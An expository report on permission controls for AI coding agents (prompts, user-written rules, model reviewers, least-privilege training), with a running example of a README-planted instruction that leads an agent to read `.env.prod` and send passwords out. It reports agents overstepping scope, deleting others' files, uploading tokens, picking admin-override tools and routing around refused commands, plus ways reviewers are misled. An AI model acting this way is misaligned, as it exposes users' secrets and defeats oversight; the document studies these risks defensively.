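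Progent suits the repair best, at least in principle. The first rules might let the agent run the test and change the source code in `~/work/shop`, but not open `.env.prod`. When the error trace leads to the rounding function, the model proposes access to `common`. Text in the README might then lead it to propose access to `~/.ssh`. Both proposals come from text that a tool returned, and the solver classifies both as expansions because each would allow something new. It can't tell which access the repair needs and which would help a thief.

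Progent can protect the keys by denying every expansion, but then the repair fails. Approving every expansion lets the repair succeed but leaves the keys' safety to the model's judgement. The developer could instead permanently forbid access to `.env.prod`, `~/.ssh`, `~/tax` and `~/work/other-client`, and have other expansions within `~/work` approved automatically. The agent could then reach `common` without interrupting her. But she would have to list her sensitive folders in advance, as she would for a sandbox that leaves reading open. If she forgot one under `~/work`, the agent would get access to it as soon as the model proposed it.

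## Asking the user to approve access

Progent can't determine whether a wider permission would help the repair or a thief, so it can leave that decision to a person. Many coding agents also ask for approval of much smaller steps. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, the harness shows the user a permission prompt and waits for an answer.

### What a permission prompt asks

In Claude Code's manual mode, the prompt for a shell command shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", and the command itself, such as `npm test`. According to Anthropic, the user can approve the command once, approve it and turn off prompts for similar commands, or refuse. A user who refuses can add a reason, which the agent receives before it continues. The harness enforces the answer, so even if a planted instruction persuades the model to run a command, the model can't approve the prompt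 itself.

In principle, prompts solve the timing problem of mount lists and predicted permissions. By the time the payment agent asks to open `~/work/common`, the developer can see from the error trace why the repair needs it. She can also use knowledge that the harness lacks, such as the fact that her shop has never had a "diagnostics" server.

For this to work, the harness has to ask about the actions that matter, but harnesses ask about reading much less than about writing. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, file reads need no approval, while edits and most shell commands do. Commands that only read, such as `cat` and `grep`, also run without a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the default rules of six coding agents. None asked before using its own file tools to read inside the project. For reads outside the project,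 Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode asked, Gemini CLI and VS Code's Copilot refused, and Cursor allowed them.

The table shows how the payment repair would probably go in Claude Code's manual mode if the agent read files with its file tools and followed the README's instructions.

| Agent's step | Does the harness ask? | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the payment test | Yes | The command `npm test` |
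| Read the library's README | No | No prompt |
| Read the rounding function in `~/work/common` | Yes | The path of the file |
| Correct the rounding function | Yes | The proposed change |
| Read `.env.prod` | No | No prompt |
| Send the passwords to the "diagnostics" address | Yes | A command that contacts the address |

The developer gets only one chance to protect her passwords, at the last step. If one of the shop's packages is infected, she might not get that chance, because her approval of `npm test` covers everything the test does.

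If the user turns off further prompts for `npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule that allows the command in every later session in that repository, whereas permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. The rule matches the text of the command, but the agent can change the code that the command runs.

### What the prompt leaves out

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They argue that users often can't tell from a command what it will do to their files. In their example, an agent asks to run `cargo build`, the ordinary command for compiling a Rust program. A malicious dependency then reads the user's SSH key and changes her shell's startup file, and neither action appears in the approval prompt.

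Even an honest request can be hard to understand. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project, it requested approval for a small shell script that began by checking whether the file existed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that prompts like this, which show a raw command on a single line, are the most common in real products and the least informative.

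One remedy is to have the user approve access to files instead of commands. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that can pause any program that tries to open a sensitive file and prompt the user, so it could catch the build script trying to read the key. It also holds the agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents using YoloFS completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same as without it, and interrupted the user less often. But the researchers' harder tests concerned destructive changes, so they provide little evidence about how well people would answer requests to read files.

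A prompt can also describe the next step accurately without revealing that an earlier step made it dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent fill the report with the raw rows of each invoice instead. The request to send it still looks harmless, because the file name is ordinary and the user has approved the auditor as a recipient. In the payment example, the agent could likewise copy the shop's passwords into a test log and then ask to upload the log.

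Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers. Each person used one design and decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The simplest prompt briefly described the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but stated their combined effect in one sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

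| Prompt design | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to help. The last design's advantage over the full log is less certain because the study was too small to rule out the possibility that they performed equally well. Better decisions also took about twice as long. At the median times, 50 prompts would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the combined effect. Few developers would accept that delay to fix a rounding error. On average, half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and the volunteers knew that judging requests was their whole task.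 People whose agents almost always ask for something harmless have much less reason to look closely.

### The 93% approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It presents this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them. Anthropic gives no sample size, time period or method for the figure.

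A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless, because the same rate can occur whether they catch every bad request or none. Suppose a share d of requests deserves refusal, and users refuse a share c of those and a share f of the acceptable requests. The approval rate is then 1 − dc − (1 − d)f. If 7% of requests are bad and users refuse exactly those, the rate is 93%. The rate is also about 93% if only 1% are bad and users approve all of those but refuse 7% of the good ones, perhaps because they wanted the work done differently.

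The figure also covers only the prompts that people see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users have at some point skipped all prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts turned off. The figure may therefore include few approvals from the users who found prompts most tiresome.

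In the same announcement, from August 2026, Anthropic gives a newer approval rate of 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But people reject a plan because they want a different one, and they rarely have that reason to reject a shell command. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users approved.

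Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous request, using 1,053 paid software testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93%. It probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the testers worked in a study environment and had no files of their own to lose. The decline over a session may also be partly due to people who click quickly, since they see more prompts and so account for more of the later responses. Anthropic published the results to justify having a model review actions by default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. Still, the testers' real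 catch rate would have to be several times higher than the measured one for a prompt to be a dependable barrier.

Much of this happened on phones first. Android used to list an app's permissions when the user installed it, and Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2012 showing that few people read or understood the list. Later studies found that people's willingness to share data depended on context, which a single list at installation can't capture. Phone apps at least ask for familiar things such as contacts or location, whereas a coding agent may ask to run a command its user has never seen.

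### Reading as the safe permission

The studies so far measure what people do when a prompt appears. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who work in software what they look for. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns held more widely. The 107 survey respondents who had noticed permission requests, or weren't sure whether they had, answered the questions about them.

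Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of using an agent to work faster.

Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Most were also more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2%) or when the request had clear limits (81.3%). Most (76.6%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. More than half said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or to email and other personal information (58.9%).

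These answers are compatible if people imagine reading source code in one case and bank statements in the other, but a real request can cover both code and sensitive data. Access to `~/work/shop` is read-only, limited to one folder and plainly relevant to the repair, so it has everything that makes practitioners comfortable, but it also includes `.env.prod`. An attacker needs only read access to the disk, and the default settings described above let the agent read that file without a prompt. Many of the people who would "never" grant access to sensitive data may already have done so by starting an agent in a folder that contains some.

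The extra caution about writing makes sense for accidental damage, but it does little to prevent leaks. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether an action can be undone. This would help with deletions, but reading would need a special case, because a disclosure can be permanent even though nothing on the disk changes.

A larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern when it asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one kind. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%. Developers therefore look most closely at requests that name a secret and least closely at requests to communicate, but in the payment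 example only the request to communicate would reveal the theft.

Developers who were careful with code in general didn't seem much more careful when approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it, since heavier users hear more stories and see more prompts. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code, however, were less likely to approve requests for secrets, private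 data or destructive commands without close review.

Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% claimed to understand fully what their agents do, which seems optimistic. The researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts and social media, and over half worked in Sweden or Brazil. The respondents also chose from prepared answers. The percentages therefore give a rough idea of which requests worry people, but they are poor evidence of how many bad requests people would catch. The gap between the 47.7% who said they read carefully and the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command doesn't measure exaggeration, because the two groups are different and a person can read a command carefully but miss what is wrong with it.

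An interviewee described another problem, which arose after they refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued another way. Agents are supposed to look for alternatives, and this one may have been harmless, but the interviewee couldn't tell. If the developer refuses to let the agent print `.env.prod`, the agent might write a short script that loads the same passwords to "check the configuration". The developer means that the agent shouldn't have the passwords at all, but the harness records only that she refused one command.

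### Rules written in advance

If people tire of prompts, an obvious improvement is to let them decide once. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. Yan calls the other seven overreach because they went beyond the request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

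One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

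| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the group that wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewer, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved over one day was too small to distinguish from chance.

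Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the harness still asked them about those actions during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

The rules about private information are the most relevant to file access. Both private-data actions in the scripted day, reading bank transactions and reading private messages, were overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked both without stopping any useful work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". When the assistant asked to read their messages, 17 of those 23 agreed.

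Part of the high approval rate could come from who saw the prompts, because the people most opposed to sharing messages had already chosen "never" and weren't asked. But that can't fully explain the result, because even with those people included, the assistant read the messages of 19 out of 35 people (54%), compared with 12 out of 34 (35%) in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt that the important limits were already in place, but Yan's experiment wasn't designed to test this. Participants in all three groups reported similarly strong feelings of control, so those feelings seem to be a poor guide to how much the agent accesses.

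Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the original request didn't call for it, whatever the participant thought of it. For example, 88% of the people who were asked to approve each action agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight, presumably because it seemed helpful. A user can reasonably accept a suggestion that she hadn't thought of. Reading private messages is harder to explain in this way. People also approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

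The experiment has other limits. It simulated one day, lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's real money or messages at risk. The assistant overstepped on its own, with no attacker trying to make the request look routine. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the first round, but leaving them out of the analysis gave a similar result, 25.0 points. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing rules. The four broad categories may also have left people little choice but "ask", because "never" on spending would have blocked the airport ride they had requested.

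Narrower rules might therefore work better. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested ConLeash, a system that offers limited permissions, such as keeping the agent inside a project folder or letting it email only addresses at one company. Its 16 participants granted limited permissions about 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with ordinary prompts. Before the test, 13 of them had said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result suggests that people sometimes grant too much access because of the choices they are offered. A developer who wants the agent to read `common` shouldn't have to choose between approving each file separately and approving them all forever.

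### Proposals and products

Researchers have proposed many ways to give users more control with less effort. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 of them, including Progent and MiniScope, and examines five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Cowork and Codex.

They looked for three qualities in the proposals. Twelve of the 21 required little effort from users, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the request. Eleven stated their rules in a precise formal way, and twelve enforced them with ordinary code or a direct question to the user rather than a model's judgement. No proposal had all three. The payment example shows the difficulty. "Don't touch anything private" takes the developer no effort to write, but something has to turn it into a list of paths before ordinary code can enforce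 it, and a model that does so may leave out `~/tax`.

The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to hand decisions to a model that the user could barely see or adjust. Sometimes they did both. Claude's chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but under it the chatbot created an email draft without asking, apparently treating the request as consent. The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It used Gmail there without approval, although the ordinary chatbot needed approval to do the same.

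Michael and Roesner could observe these closed products only from the outside, in May and June 2026, and some behaviour may have changed since. Their review of the proposals is less likely to become outdated quickly. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, which matters for anyone who clicks "Yes" too soon, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions. Commercial agents generally did better. One exception was Cowork, where Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to take back access to a folder. A new session started without the permission, but an old one stayed in the app's history and still had access when they reopened it.

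## Letting a model make the permission decision

Some systems have a model answer permission requests so that the user doesn't have to. The model can predict what this user would say, or it can judge whether the action is safe and fits the task the user gave. The two approaches can lead to different decisions. If a user approves everything, a model that accurately predicts her answers would let the agent read her passwords, while a model that judges safety might not.

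### Predicting the user's answer

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could give data to a tool, such as a travel booking service or a bank. For each piece of data, they chose whether to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. Five of the questions also included requests for data the task didn't need.

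People's choices depended on both the subject and the data itself. They chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. On travel questions, they chose it 33% of the time for a booking tool and 18% for a cloud drive that held documents such as passport scans. Younger people and those more familiar with AI tended to share more freely. When the assistant asked for unneeded data, the proportion of people who never chose "always share" rose from 17% to 26%.

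Most people were fairly consistent within a topic and often agreed with each other, which makes prediction possible. The predictor gives a language model the new request, the person's past decisions, and some facts about the person, such as age range and attitude to privacy. It also uses collaborative filtering, which finds people who gave similar answers and predicts this person's decision from theirs. When that prediction is reliable enough, the language model receives it as another example.

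The predictor matched people's answers 85.1% of the time. It allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. When it acted only on its most confident predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 26% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

Giving the predictor a person's answers to one to four earlier questions raised its accuracy from 66.9% to 77.7%. People allowed 69% of the requests in the test data, so a program that allowed every request would have been slightly more accurate than the predictor without past answers. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) also found that a description of a person is a poor guide to that person's decisions. It tested nine newer models with such descriptions but no past decisions, and the best model matched people's answers 40.4% of the time. Most of its questions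 had four or five possible answers, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

The 85.1% probably overstates how well the predictor would work in daily use. Wu and colleagues tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, but on average more than half of people's answers applied to only one occasion. Those one-time answers may well include many of the harder decisions.

### Agreement with the user

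Wu and colleagues count a prediction as correct when it matches what the person chose, whether or not the task needed the data, so a perfect predictor would repeat people's decisions to share unneeded data. They don't report accuracy separately for requests for unneeded data, but they do report how often people shared it. People shared it 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary.

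Suppose the developer in the payment example has let agents read her project files for months. The predictor would probably allow reads of both `.env.prod`, because it is in the project, and `~/work/common`, because she shares code readily. Nothing in particular would lead it to distinguish the read prompted by an error trace from the one prompted by a planted instruction.

### What Claude Code's reviewer receives

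Claude Code's auto mode takes the second approach, in which a separate model reviews actions before they run. Anthropic designed it mainly to stop agents that misjudge what the user wants. In one internal incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

The harness allows file reads, searches and most edits inside the project without sending them to the reviewer. The reviewer handles most other actions, including shell commands that can change something, web requests and edits outside the project.

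The harness gives the reviewer the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls except simple lookups. It leaves out the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also leaves out tool results, so instructions planted in a README don't reach the reviewer. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reads a file containing an instruction to post `.env` to an outside address. The reviewer can recognise, without seeing the file, that the user never asked for this.

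Because the reviewer doesn't see tool results, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. The agent still receives tool results, so a separate filter scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reasons about the same information at more length in the second stage and makes the final decision. The harness reports each block to the agent so that the agent can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

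The reviewer follows rules written in ordinary language. By default, these prohibit sending sensitive data to outside addresses, searching for credentials the agent can use and destroying files that existed before the session. The user can override many of the rules by asking for a specific action. According to Anthropic, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite that branch's history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A user's request can't override the built-in rule against data exfiltration.

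### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the reviewer on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on real actions that had gone too far, and on artificial attempts to steal data.

| Test | Actions | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data thefts missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

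The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. These results are for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default reviewer is now Claude Sonnet 5.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

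Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. The second group may be small, since only 13.6% of the software testers in the company's study, described earlier, refused a clearly dangerous command. That command was different from the actions in these tests, so the percentages can't be compared directly to measure how much better the model reviewer is, but they suggest that it catches more than a typical person clicking through prompts.

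### Codex's reviewer

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it applies only when the agent asks to do something its sandbox or settings don't already allow. As of May 2026, Auto-review was off by default, and the user made these decisions.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the reviewer's effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone if there had been no reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

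Codex's reviewer receives much more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it usually gets the agent's messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's private reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. It can therefore look up whose job "abc123" is, but it may also read the text that misled the agent.

In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. It missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, and 0.7% of artificial injection attacks that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The miss rate for injections rose to 9.8% when the tests included attacks that deleted or altered data, though the researchers considered most of the additional misses minor.

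These figures can't show whether Codex's reviewer is better than Claude Code's, because each company wrote its own tests and the two reviewers handle different actions. Neither set of tests measures how well the reviewer would resist an attacker who studies it and keeps trying. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees, and they say that people and automated systems trying to defeat Auto-review found ways to mislead it.

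### Requests with unstated limits

AmPermBench tests reviewers on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, where the user's request often has unclear limits. In its first test of Claude Code's auto mode, about four in five out-of-scope actions went ahead, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Some of these actions never reached the reviewer, but it approved most of those that did.

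AmPermBench deliberately uses unclear requests, so its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate. The difference shows how much a miss rate depends on the choice of test. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have responded publicly to the results.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions and blocked between 10% and 37% of legitimate ones. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files, and the reviewer let it delete another person's files. The benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit.

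Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool result. No reviewer could have known these rules, and switching to stronger models didn't reliably help. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. With that sentence, the agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

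Much of the problem therefore seems to be that users don't say what they mean. A user answering her own prompts has an advantage because she may know which files belong to a colleague, even if she never thought to say so. To state the limits beforehand, she would have to think of them. The researchers took their sentences from the answer key, so real users would probably write less complete ones.

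Some errors remained even with clear limits. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, usually because the possible damage looked small or reversible. That reasoning would be particularly unsafe for file reads, since nobody can undo a disclosure.

### Reading `common` and reading `.env.prod`

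In the payment example, a reviewer could in principle do better than a fixed list of folders. It could recognise from the name that `.env.prod` probably holds live passwords, which the agent has no reason to read when fixing a rounding error in a test. It could also recognise that the repair depends on `~/work/common`. But neither product normally sends these reads to its reviewer. The table assumes that settings are otherwise at their defaults and that the agent reads files with its file tools.

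| Agent's action | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Read the function in `common` | The harness asks the developer if this is the first read outside the project | Allowed without review |
| Read `.env.prod` | Allowed without review | Allowed without review |
| Correct the function in `common` | The reviewer decides without the error trace | The reviewer decides and can use the error trace |
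| Send the passwords to the "diagnostics" address | The reviewer should block it | The reviewer should block it |

Claude Code would therefore prompt the developer before reading a harmless library but not before reading the passwords. According to Anthropic, one of her options at the prompt is to keep allowing any reads outside the project. If she picks it so that the agent can open `common`, the file tools can later open her tax records and SSH keys without another prompt. She could instead approve only this read, or refuse it and add `common` to the session as a working folder.

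Reviewing every read adds delay, since an agent may open dozens of files for one repair. A read also exposes nothing to an outsider until the data leaves the computer, so a reviewer can still protect passwords the agent has read by blocking their upload. But the reviewer must be able to see the upload as a separate action. If the developer has a rule that allows `npm test`, Claude Code runs that command without review, and an infected package could read and send `.env.prod` during the test unless a sandbox blocks the connection.

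Reviewing reads would also make it harder to choose between the two designs. The request to fix a payment test doesn't mention `common`, so a reviewer without tool results would have to guess why the agent is trying to read it. A reviewer with the error trace could see the reason, but it would probably receive the README as well. Yang and colleagues found that, once the limits were explicit, adding tool results cut the average miss rate from 9% to 2%, but they didn't test reviewers on tool results that contained planted instructions.

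### Tireless, but hard to inspect

The best argument for a model reviewer is that it doesn't get tired or bored. The testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, whereas a model can apply the same instructions to the thousandth action as to the first. In Yan's experiment, people with a model's help blocked nearly as much overreach as those who approved every action themselves.

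But the reviewer is also a language model, and false claims of authority can mislead it. *SudoBench* (2026) found that models carried out most unauthorised requests when they had no information about who was allowed to do what. Full information about permissions helped, but false claims of authority in a document still influenced some models, and on average they failed 37% to 39% of the requests they should have carried out. These models were acting as agents, not reviewers, but a reviewer makes the same kind of judgement.

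Users can inspect the rules more easily than the decisions. OpenAI publishes Codex's review policy, and Claude Code can print its own rules. But the rules are prose, so reading them doesn't reveal exactly what the model will allow. Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source code, so *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, had to test it from inside Claude Code. When the user's message contained the instruction for an action, auto mode allowed every action the study tried. A reviewer that relies on the user's words should be more permissive in that case, but a developer who pastes in someone else's setup instructions may give them the same authority as the developer's own.

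A developer can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent to leave `.env.prod` alone. Anthropic says the reviewer treats such an instruction as a reason to block an action, but can lose it when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. The reviewer also doesn't check ordinary file reads, so if the agent ignored the instruction, it could still read the passwords with its file tools. For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness applies before the reviewer is involved.

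## Short-lived access and agents that take more than they need

A deny rule keeps an agent away from files its user has thought to protect. The agent chooses how to use its remaining access, and tests with no attacker involved show that agents often use more authority than a task needs. Researchers have tried to change this through training and labels on tools. One proposal would charge an agent for extra access and withdraw that access after a set time.

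### Choosing the stronger tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents choose tools with more authority than they need, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any one of which can complete it. Three are standard, and three have more authority than the task requires. In one scenario, a user asks for a higher rate limit on a service in a staging environment, where developers try out changes. Any of the standard tools could have raised the limit, but Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, immediately picked an administrator override that skips the usual checks.

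A choice counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool while at least one standard tool remains untried. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

In 99 of the scenarios, the stronger tools expose more data than the task needs. These scenarios most closely resemble an agent reading too many files. In them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached 1.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 10.1% and DeepSeek-v3.2 38.4%. Most models overreached more often when the stronger tool offered administrator rights or skipped a safety check.

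### What a temporary error does

The first call to each standard tool in ToolPrivBench fails with a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", and the second succeeds. The stronger tools work on the first call. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in another 13 after trying a single standard tool and in 35 more after trying two.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran two small Qwen models with and without these errors. The models used a tool with more privilege than they needed in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when every tool worked the first time, and in 56.6% and 63.4% with the errors. Real tools rarely all fail on the first try, so the benchmark probably exaggerates how often this happens in practice, but timeouts and busy servers are common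 in software work.

Similarly, if the file tool times out while opening the rounding function during the payment repair, the agent might search all of `~/work` with a shell command instead of trying again. The search would put lines from the other client's code into the context, even though nobody had planted an instruction.

### Training agents to hold back

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It made two models much safer by that measure, but the over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the other. This isn't very surprising, because the requests in ToolPrivBench are harmless, so agents shouldn't refuse them.

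Yang and colleagues therefore trained three small Qwen models to prefer weaker tools. The models learned from worked examples, then practised in simulated tasks for a reward. Finishing with standard tools alone earned a base reward of 1. Using a stronger tool after trying all the standard ones earned 0.3, and using one too early earned −1. Training reduced Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on tests of general ability. An instruction to follow least privilege helped less, particularly after errors.

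In the practice tasks, as in the test, each standard tool failed once and then worked. The models may partly have learned that a second try always succeeds, which isn't true of real software.

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) show how narrow such learning can be. They trained a small model on 1,500 terminal and MCP tasks, penalizing access beyond what each task needed. On their own test tasks, the share of runs completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. In task families absent from training, the original model made 52 attempts to read forbidden data and the trained model made none. But on ToolPrivBench, the training lowered the over-privileged rate only from 45.2% to 45.0%. Another 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, reduced it to 38.1%, and adding an instruction to the prompt reduced it to 26.7%.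 Tu and Tu recommend using this training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

### Limits written in a skill

Many agents use skills, which are written guides to particular kinds of task. A skill may include rules about what the agent is allowed to do, for example that it can list files but not change them. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models choose a suitably narrow skill and then keep to its limits. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and files.

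Depending on the model, 35.5% to 52.7% of skill choices failed, nearly always because the model picked a broader skill than the request needed. Failure rates were 3% to 17% when the request made its scope clear, and 75% to 87% when the wording suggested a broader scope than the user needed. The tests of automated reviewers found a similar problem with unstated limits.

In the second task, the models received the full skill document and a list of tools, and 45.2% to 66.6% of their choices failed. On the file tasks alone, they chose tools outside the expected set in 23% to 49% of cases. Li and colleagues conclude that software outside the model has to enforce a skill's limits, because models don't reliably follow written limits.

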